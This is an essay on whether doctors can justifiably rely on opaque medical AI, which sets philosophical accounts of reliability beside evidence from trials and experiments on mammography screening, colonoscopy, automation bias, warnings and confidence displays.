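1. Medicine already relies, with good reason, on drugs and instruments whose workings their users do not understand.
2. Evidence from outside an algorithm, such as validation and track record, can show that the algorithm is reliable.
3. Good evidence that a process is reliable justifies believing its results, even if nobody can explain how it works.

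If all three are true, opacity alone is no reason to withhold trust.

The history of medicine supports the comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a theory of how breast cancer spreads made them seem necessary, until trials showed that less extensive surgery worked as well. In these cases, careful testing was a better guide than a theory of why the treatment should work.

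Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the claim about outside evidence under the name computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. For the ECG software, these would amount to the following:

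- verification and validation, which compare its outputs with known answers and with measurements such as echocardiograms
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or an accident of how developers built the model
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts, here cardiologists as well as programmers.

None of these indicators requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán (2025) later regrouped them in *Beyond transparency* into technical performance, scientific practice and acceptance by the relevant communities. He defines reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. A good record is evidence of that propensity, but a lucky run of correct answers would not make an algorithm reliable.

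Durán uses an example to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported a score of 0.954. The score means that the network ranked a random criminal above a random non-criminal about 95% of the time, though Durán reads it as being right about 95% of the time. The network did very well on the technical tests under either reading, but Durán argues that it gave no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because nothing in established science supports reading criminality from a face. The photographs of the two groups could easily have differed in some other way.

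This makes computational reliabilism more demanding than "it worked in testing", but harder to apply. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán says the indicators come in degrees and none guarantees reliability, but he does not say how to weigh them when they conflict. If validation is excellent but cardiologists do not know what the ECG software detects, a doctor would need to know which indicator matters more.

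### Are models like instruments?

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep-learning models, but denies that past success alone is enough to justify it. Developers usually test a model on cases drawn from the same source as its training data. Many models can score equally well on such a test and then behave differently in use, and developers cannot tell from the scores which of these models they have. In some kinds of data, unusual events are each rare but common as a group, so even a large test set will miss many of them.

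Duede then asks whether models deserve the kind of trust people give to instruments. A mercury thermometer is reliable because heat makes mercury expand, whether or not the user knows why. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. In each case, a physical process connects the instrument with what it measures, so people can rely on the instrument without understanding that process once they have established the conditions under which it works.

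Other instruments, such as computer weather simulations, are reliable because they follow a procedure based on principles that scientists understand. Nobody could check every step by hand, but people can examine the equations and the methods for solving them. According to Duede, a trained network fits neither description, because its output comes from a learned mathematical function and nobody knows what principles that function embodies or where they stop applying.

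Trusting a network's output differs from trusting an expert because nobody can check the network's reasons, if it has any. A physicist may rely on a mathematician's reputation and on review by other mathematicians to accept a theorem whose proof she cannot follow, but her trust is sound only because somebody has checked the proof itself.

A reliabilist can answer the point about past success quite easily, because computational reliabilism also draws on robustness tests, expert judgement and a history that includes failures, which are meant to reveal problems that a single test set misses. The point about instruments is harder to answer. An ECG is physically linked to the heart, and a weak heart may change the electrical signal in some lawful way, but the step from signal to diagnosis depends on what the network happened to learn. Mercury obeys the same laws in every hospital, whereas no known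 law guarantees that a learned function will handle recordings from a new manufacturer's ECG machine as it handled those from the old one.

No known principle extends a network's test results beyond the conditions tested. Duede's argument therefore shows that outside evidence supports a narrower claim for a network than for a thermometer, but not that such evidence is worthless.

### Testing software like a drug

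Drugs seem a better comparison than thermometers because how a drug works is often unknown. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, identify three features that drug development shares with machine learning. Both begin with associations whose causes are uncertain, can proceed without a theory of why something works, and involve processes too complex to follow. Randomised trials can still establish that a drug works, so they might do the same for software, as EAGLE did for the ECG model.

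Ratti and Zuchowski accept this as a source of ideas, but not as proof that the same method will work. They point out that a drug trial tests a molecule at a certain dose and schedule, in certain patients, and for a certain outcome, rather than the molecule alone. Developers adjust these conditions until they find a combination that helps, and they learn roughly where the benefit stops. A doctor who prescribes the drug then judges whether her patient falls within those limits.

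Ratti and Zuchowski propose describing a model in the same way. Its developers should state who is meant to use it, on which hardware and software, with what kind of data and for what purpose, and how they measured its performance. They then distinguish two kinds of reliability. A system has ensemble-reliability if it works under the conditions its developers specified. It has use-reliability if the available information lets someone judge whether it will work in a new place. A trial can establish ensemble-reliability without giving a hospital enough information to judge whether the system will work there.

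The comparison is imperfect because drugs are more consistent than models. A tablet contains the same chemical in every pharmacy and does not change after approval, whereas a software update can change a model overnight. A model's performance can also depend on which company made the hospital's ECG machine. However, a model is much easier than a drug to test at a new hospital, because the hospital can run it on last year's ECGs.

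Durán and Jongsma concede that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. So the reliabilist can accept nearly everything in this account. But "the model is reliable" is then incomplete without the institution where the model is used, much like "the drug is safe" without a dose.

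### Who answers for the result?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises an objection that more testing cannot answer. Many philosophers hold that modern science depends on trust between people, because no researcher can check everything her colleagues do. They distinguish this trust from reliance, such as a climber's reliance on a rope. The climber is disappointed if the rope breaks, but a trusted colleague can betray a researcher because she is responsible for what she does.

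On this view, using an instrument one doesn't understand is acceptable because somebody else understands it and can answer for it. A person crossing a bridge, for example, trusts the engineers rather than the steel. Koskinen argues that this condition fails for deep networks, because even their developers cannot fully grasp how they work, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for their results. Koskinen says computational reliabilism describes current scientific practice well but ignores the difference between trust and reliance.

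Developers may fail to foresee some of the ways a classifier can go wrong. In 2018, Brown and colleagues published a small printed patch of swirling colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked. Developers could have tested their classifiers on millions of ordinary photographs without discovering the weakness.

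Durán and Jongsma reply to a similar worry by pointing out that doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain. This does not answer Koskinen, because physicists and engineers do understand MRI scanners. Lithium is a better example for the reliabilist. Nobody fully understands how it works, yet its manufacturers are responsible for its purity, regulators for approving it, and doctors for the dose. Responsibility for a model could be divided similarly, with named people responsible for the choice of test hospitals, the threshold, each update and the decision to keep using it.

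This would not restore the full chain that Koskinen describes, because it still ends with people who know that the model works but not how. But it does address the practical worry that nobody is to blame when something goes wrong. Some choices, such as where to set the threshold, also depend on values, but people can make them openly even if the network's internal steps are obscure.

### A flag at the eleventh hospital

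Suppose developers have validated an ECG model at ten hospitals, and it now flags a patient at an eleventh. The doctor sees nothing wrong on the ECG, and the patient feels well.

If doctors cannot see a weak heart on an ECG, the trace will usually look normal to the doctor whether the flag is right or wrong. A normal-looking trace is therefore very little evidence for or against the flag, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A visible abnormality, a loose electrode or another patient's name on the recording would still matter.

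If the new hospital and the ten earlier ones are exchangeable, as conformal prediction requires of patients, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the one where the model performs worst. The model therefore has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of doing worse at the new hospital than at any of the ten. Testing at more hospitals would reduce that chance, but testing more patients at the same ten would not. If the ten are all large teaching hospitals with the same brand of ECG machine and the new one is a rural clinic that uses a different brand, the hospitals are not exchangeable, and the chance could be much higher.

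When the software reports that a patient has a weak heart today, the dispute makes almost no difference to what the doctor should do. Suppose 40% of flagged patients at the ten hospitals had a weak heart, odds of 2 to 3. If the software flags healthy people three times as often at the eleventh hospital and nothing else differs, the odds fall to 2 to 9, or about 18%. That would still justify an echocardiogram, a painless ultrasound scan. The reliabilist, Duede and Koskinen could all recommend one, because it replaces reliance on the model with a measurement that people understand.

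Now suppose the echocardiogram is normal, and the model's output is a 20% risk that the heart will weaken within five years. The doctor must decide whether to start a drug with side effects, and no scan can tell her whether the estimate is right. Each view now gives different advice:

| View | What it implies for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Computational reliabilism (Durán and Jongsma) | Believe the estimate if validation, robustness tests, past use and expert judgement support it in a hospital like this one, then decide with the patient what to do. |
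| Duede | Do not treat the results from ten hospitals as sufficient. Look for evidence of how the model behaves under local conditions. |
| Ratti and Zuchowski | Compare this hospital's patients, ECG machines, software and staff with the conditions in which the model worked, and distrust the estimate if they differ. |
| Koskinen | Find out who can answer for the model. If nobody can do so fully, recognise that using it is reliance, not trust in a responsible colleague. |

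This applies Duede's and Koskinen's arguments about scientists to doctors. Duede doesn't say exactly what evidence would be enough.

The hospital can resolve part of the disagreement before it uses the model by running it on ECGs stored more than five years ago and looking up what happened to the patients. If the records include 200 flagged patients with an average predicted risk of 20%, about 40 should have developed a weak heart. The standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so the hospital could easily distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 8%. Some patients will have moved away or received treatment, and care may have changed since. Even so, this would give the doctor better evidence about her own patients than results from additional distant hospitals would.

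A doctor who trusts an algorithm's prediction still has to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. For the sake of safety, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can believe the prediction and still weigh the two possible errors differently, and the patient, or in this case the parents, may also have a view on how to weigh them.

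### Whether a heat map would help

Hospitals often want explanations for software's outputs. For images and signals, a common explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the input that most affected the output. The doctor at the eleventh hospital might see one section of each heartbeat coloured red.

Durán and Jongsma object that the heat map comes from another algorithm and may be misleading or leave out things that mattered, so the doctor needs a reason to trust the heat map as well as the original output. Duede adds that these methods estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly. They do not reveal the general rule the network follows, so the doctor cannot use them to find where the rule stops working. Duede cites tests from 2018 in which some heat maps looked much the same after researchers had scrambled the network's learned weights, which means those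 maps could not have been showing what the network learned.

Žliobaitė also argues that explaining why a learned instrument produced an output may do little to show whether the measurement is valid. Even if a perfectly faithful map showed the doctor which part of the heartbeat affected the score, she would look there and still see nothing wrong.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves, make doctors working with software more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy for each product. A heat map can also serve as a warning. If the red area covers a burst of interference from a loose electrode, the doctor has a good reason to repeat the ECG. A map that highlights a plausible part of the heartbeat is much weaker evidence that the software's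 flag is right, because a wrong flag could easily come with the same picture.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) prefers models that people can interpret from the start over both reliabilism and explanations added afterwards. The best-known example supporting this view comes from Caruana and colleagues, who studied models that predict deaths from pneumonia. A neural network rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The data were correct, since hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care and more of them survived. But using the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

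Validation at ten hospitals would not have caught this problem if all ten treated asthma the same way, because the predictions would have been accurate at each. This case is probably the strongest example against relying on outside evidence. A reliabilist can reply that the developers validated the wrong thing, and that a trial of the decision to send patients home would have exposed the danger. But such a trial might have harmed patients first, whereas anyone reading an interpretable model would have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk and asked why.

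Checking the weight a model gives each input depends on understanding what the inputs mean. A doctor knows what asthma is, so she can question the weight a model gives it. An ECG, by contrast, is a long series of voltages. If a neural network has found a pattern in it that cardiologists have never described, showing them which voltages the network used will not tell them whether the pattern makes medical sense.

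## What people do with machine outputs

Patients may do worse after doctors start using a model that their hospital considers reliable, because a doctor can follow the model when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. The model's error rate doesn't measure either mistake, so researchers have to compare how well people decide with and without the software.

### When the pair beats either alone

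Automation bias makes people accept wrong outputs, or stop looking when the software marks nothing. Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people reject or ignore a correct output. In the London breast-screening study, for example, the arbitrating readers overruled Google's software on 48 cancers that it had marked in the right place. Hospitals hope that a person and a machine together will do better than either could alone, which Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) call complementarity in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*.

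Complementarity is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose software answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and a reader working alone answers 800 correctly, divided like this:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 740 | 60 |
| Reader wrong | 160 | 40 |

The reader and the software are both right on 740 questions. They disagree on another 220, of which the software gets 160 right and the reader gets 60 right. If the reader always defers to the software, the pair gets 900 right, the same as the software alone. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, the pair gets 740 + 80 + 30 = 850 on average. But if she overrules it in half of the disagreements where it is wrong and only a tenth of those where it is right, the pair gets 740 + 144 + 30 = 914.

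In general, the pair beats the software only if

share of wrong answers she overrules ÷ share of correct answers she overrules > 160 ÷ 60, or about 2.7,

counting only the questions on which they disagree. This is a likelihood ratio for her objections. A reader who is less accurate than the software can raise her own score by copying it, but the pair then does no better than the software would without her. To add anything, she has to be able to tell when it is wrong.

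A reader needs stronger evidence to overrule more accurate software. If an update raised the software's accuracy to 95% and left 180 questions that only the software answered correctly and 30 that only the reader did, her objections would need a likelihood ratio above 6 to justify overruling it.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged pairs of face photographs. In the first, 94 participants judged 192 pairs, most of them with predictions from Facenet, an open face-recognition model that was right about 93% of the time. Participants generally did better with the predictions than without them, but they often accepted wrong ones. As a group, participants did not beat the software alone in any of the experiments. Some individuals did, but each condition of the first experiment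 had only 48 pairs, so a few would probably have done so by luck.

### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI or to screening in which two radiologists read each mammogram without it. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis.

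In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that Transpara graded 1 to 9, and two read those with grade 10, according to Larsen and colleagues. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, brings together the final results and two earlier analyses of the trial:

| | With AI | Without AI |
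|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

The workload reduction follows almost directly from the triage rule. If about a tenth of examinations receive grade 10, radiologists make 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is 45% fewer. The trial therefore had to test whether dropping most second readings would make radiologists miss more cancers.

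An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women was somewhat reassuring. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. Screening found more cancers in the AI group, 6.1 per 1,000 compared with 5.1, but the difference could still just about be due to chance. In the whole trial, the detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

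Roughly two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from having fewer appear afterwards. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while the measured rate of interval cancers was only 0.2 lower. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, so the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

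An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes a more favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, since invasive cancers are less likely to be harmless than those still confined to the milk ducts. But we can't tell from a tumour's size whether it would have grown. Only longer follow-up of both groups can show how many of the extra diagnoses helped.

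### Why the 12% fall is not established

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. This design makes sense when the new method saves work. The researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method can be, a limit called the margin. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

The margin in MASAI was a 20% increase in interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI group passed narrowly, and it would have failed with a margin of 15%. If the true ratio were 1.18, about 32 more women in every 100,000 would have an interval cancer. Whether halving the reading would justify that increase is a judgement.

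The widely reported 12% fall in interval cancers comes from subtracting 0.88, the ratio of the two groups' rates, from 1. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that AI screening "achieved a 12% reduction", and a radiologist it quoted called the improvement clinically relevant. But the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Chance typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), which is more than the 11 observed. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 41% of the time.

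A real fall of 12% is still possible, but a trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 175 here. Such a trial would have to include more than a million women.

The interval cancers in the AI group also appeared less dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive cancers compared with 89 in the other group, 38 larger tumours compared with 48, and 43 of the more aggressive types compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive. Even the largest gap, 16, is only about 1.6 times the typical chance variation, and the three comparisons count many of the same cancers.

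Ignacio Miranda Gómez, the radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the trial used one AI product and one type of mammography machine in one country. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The trial tested the triage and the marks together, so a clinic that bought the software only to mark images could not assume the same gain. Neither could a clinic that used a different version.

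### When the advice is wrong

A trial like MASAI averages results over cases the software got right and cases it got wrong. Software that is usually right can therefore improve the average while harming patients whose cases it gets wrong. Laboratory experiments can show this harm by including many of the software's errors.

Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned the standard BI-RADS category to 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

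| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The gaps between the columns overstate the harm, because right suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column above what the readers would have scored alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a screening programme.

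Software can also mislead by marking nothing. In an eye-tracking study, ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many software errors.

These results are compatible with a benefit like MASAI's. Suppose software marks 85 of 100 cancers, and its marks raise the share of those 85 that a reader finds from 75% to 90%, a gain of about 13 cancers. If the share she finds of the other 15 falls from 71% to 39%, she misses about 5 more. The programme finds about 8 more cancers overall, but a woman whose cancer the software misses would have had a better chance of having it found if the reader had worked without the software.

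Similar harm occurs outside radiology. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. They all saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

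Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%, and the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. The researchers measured performance by how much more concern people gave to emergencies than to other patients. If someone rates emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4 without AI, the gap is 3 points. A 100% fall would mean equal concern for both groups, and a larger fall would mean more concern for the patients who are not in danger.

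*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, explains that the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily without it. In principle, the nurses could have corrected the algorithm on these cases, but when they saw its misleading predictions, they got the cases wrong too. The AI notes made little difference, even when they did not support the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

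Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the study used ten past cases that included deliberately poor AI performance. It therefore doesn't estimate how often AI would harm patients on a ward. The researchers reply that testing only with good predictions would have hidden the danger.

People may follow bad advice from anyone. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But software can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague usually misleads one clinic.

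### Losing the skill to work without it

Doctors who come to depend on software may also do worse without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy raises the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become bowel cancer. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. Most of the extra adenomas in the trial with the larger gain were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed bowel cancer.

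Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Chance is an unlikely explanation, but others remain besides loss of skill. The researchers did not assign the periods at random or compare the centres with others that had no AI. The patients may have changed between periods, or the season may have mattered. After the centres introduced AI, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. The doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully after getting used to the marks. A more convincing study would randomly assign doctors to work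 with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

If the fall is real, it matters most to a clinic that uses the software only some of the time. Suppose the software adds 9 percentage points when it is on, as in the larger trial, and using it subtracts 6 points whenever it is off. The clinic would gain overall only if it used the software in more than 40% of examinations. These figures come from different hospitals, so the 40% is only a rough guide. A clinic that always uses the software would notice the loss only when the software failed.

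People can also adopt a machine's mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, participants who had worked with a biased system kept making its characteristic error after they stopped using it.

### Warning people about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a simple warning could prevent this. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from tissue images by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 images with the help of software that consistently made one type of error, then 25 without it. Most people can do this task well alone, and the software's mistakes were easy to see.

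In the first experiment, with 175 people, the researchers told one group that the software was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. The two figures mean the same thing, but the group that heard the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and copied the software's bias less afterwards. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make mistakes also reduced the copying.

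The third experiment included a group who classified every image without software. The warning gave some protection, but people who used the software still made more errors than this group, so the best remedy for this task would have been to switch the software off.

Kokje and colleagues got a different result with faces. They told participants that the software was 95% accurate, told them it was 70% accurate, or gave no figure, although its accuracy was the same each time. Performance improved most when participants received no figure. Seeing any figure below 100% may have reminded people that the software makes mistakes and led them to reject good advice along with the bad.

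The two results are consistent if warnings make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. General suspicion helps a person who is more accurate than the software, as in the tissue task, and hurts one who is less accurate, as with Facenet.

Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's suggestions altered to include serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

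### Showing the machine's confidence

Another idea is to show the software's confidence in each prediction, so that people know when to doubt it. Kokje and colleagues added a similarity rating to each prediction of "match" or "mismatch". The rating improved performance slightly and made participants more certain of their decisions, but it did not help them reject wrong predictions. Greater certainty is a doubtful benefit if people don't get better at spotting errors, especially if they then stop looking for other evidence.

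Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies that did not find better-calibrated confidence more helpful. In one, people did better with confidence that the researchers had deliberately skewed. In the other, showing confidence helped equally whether or not it was calibrated.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer the explanation that the person often has information the software lacks. Suppose software gives 100 patients a 70% chance of disease, and 70 of them have it. The doctor has also examined them and strongly suspects disease in 50, of whom 95% have it. Among the other 50, only 45% do. The software is perfectly calibrated, yet its 70% is wrong for both groups. To help her, it would have to be calibrated separately for each group, which would require her judgment as an input.

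*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tests whether people can learn better judgement from a machine's stated confidence. 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then practised while seeing predictions from a network that was 94% accurate, and finally judged 120 new cells without help.

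All the participants saw predictions from the same network, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate network because it had learned from human estimates. Another group saw corrected probabilities, which matched the network's accuracy and so were often close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the network's answers.

Expected calibration error fell by about 4.6 percentage points among people who had seen the network's original, miscalibrated probabilities, and barely changed in the other groups. At the start, participants classified only about 70% of cells correctly, but almost half of their estimates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Seeing the original network's less extreme probabilities seems to have led them to give fewer extreme estimates. The corrected network was accurate enough to justify probabilities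 near 0% or 100%, but a novice who copied them would be overconfident.

The participants' accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, with no clear difference between the groups. They may therefore have learned to be less certain about every cell, rather than which cells were difficult. If so, the same display could make an already cautious person worse. The finding also does not support showing doctors miscalibrated probabilities when they treat patients, because the experiment measured what people had learned after the network was removed. A doctor who operates only when the chance of disease is above 80% needs that probability to be accurate.

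### Judging before seeing the output

If people are influenced by any output they see, the software can withhold it until they have decided. Telling them to ignore it is not enough. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were more accurate when the software was right, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it.

In a study of 15,356 women in Germany, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the results from the AI software, Transpara. If either radiologist suspected cancer, or if Transpara gave its top grade, the case went to a meeting where the radiologists could see the software's output.

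| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The software helped find ten more cancers but led to 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls, or about 15 recalls for each extra cancer. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly, so this study also does not show how many of the extra diagnoses helped.

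The radiologists found 13 cancers to which the software had not given its top grade. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type with only 12 cases in the whole study. If the lack of a top grade had made the radiologists less alert, as in the eye-tracking study, they might have missed some of these 13 cancers.

Without a group of radiologists who saw the output from the start, the study can't show how much the blinding helped. It also counted women as free of cancer if nobody recommended further tests, so the table leaves out cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

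Using two blinded readers for every woman creates more work, and a programme short of radiologists may not have the staff for it. MASAI's arrangement saved nearly half of the reading and relied on a simpler precaution, in which readers first looked at the images without the marks. Blinding also protects only the initial judgement, and the group that makes the final decision can still reject a correct mark, as the London arbitrators did.

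### Combining answers or dividing the cases

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by never showing the doctor the software's output. Instead, a formula could combine her answer with the software's, or a program could send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues examine whether the result is calibrated when the doctor and the software are each calibrated on their own.

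Combining loses part of what the doctor knows, because the formula receives her answer but not how sure she was. Suppose she sees equal numbers of two kinds of case that look the same to the software. Cancer is present in 90% of one kind and 60% of the other, and she says "cancer" at those same rates. When she says "cancer", 60% of the cases are of the 90% kind and 40% are of the 60% kind, so the combined probability is

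0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

The formula therefore gives 78% to both kinds, which is too low for one and too high for the other. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible formula generally has this problem. It can stay calibrated with respect to the software's information, but not the doctor's. Asking her for a probability could help, but people's stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

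A method by Kerrigan and colleagues uses Bayes' rule:

combined odds = software's odds × (how often she says "cancer" when it is present ÷ how often she says it when it is absent)

If the software gives a patient even odds of cancer, and a doctor who says "cancer" for 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of healthy patients says it for this one, the combined odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. This assumes that, among patients with the same true diagnosis, her mistakes are unrelated to the software's output. If the same dense tissue confuses them both, she might say "cancer" for 40% of the healthy patients whom the software flags as suspicious. If her rate for patients with cancer is still 80%, the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the assumption fails as the software approaches the best possible prediction, so the combined probabilities become less reliable as the software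 improves.

Dividing the cases between the software and the doctor avoids this problem because only one of them answers each question, and the answer keeps its source's calibration. But the program that assigns the cases has to identify where each does better. Software that abstains uses only its own confidence, whereas this program must also estimate the doctor's chance of being right from the data it has. If she does better because she has felt a lump that does not appear in the image, the program cannot identify which cases to send her. Better private information increases what the hospital gains from sending her the right cases, but also makes those cases harder for the program to identify.

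### Rare, hurried and unfamiliar decisions

Cancer screening offers unusually good conditions for using AI. A radiologist reads thousands of similar images and can check a mark made by the AI by looking at that spot on the image. She can also discuss a doubtful case with colleagues before recalling anyone. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, later reveal many of the programme's mistakes. Without these conditions, people are less likely to notice when the machine is wrong.

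Rare errors are the hardest to learn from. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a doctor who uses it once a week will see a mistake about once every two years, and may not recognise it. Frequent errors can also go unnoticed. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no count of the patients the model missed.

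Emergencies leave little time to check software's output, but software can still help if its output is easy to confirm. In a trial at four US stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries on CT scans and alerted the team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. A doctor can check such an alert on the scan in moments, whereas a nurse who sees an 85% chance of an emergency would have to reassess the whole patient to confirm it.

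Unfamiliar and open-ended problems are harder still. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six complex written cases. One group could use GPT-4, and the other had only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This looks like under-reliance, but the trial did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit. Some may have written poor prompts, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now old, but a more accurate model would not necessarily change the result, because the doctors already had access to better answers than their own.

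Sánchez suggests that checking a mark on an image takes little effort, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it fits both the gains in screening and the lack of a gain in Goh's trial.

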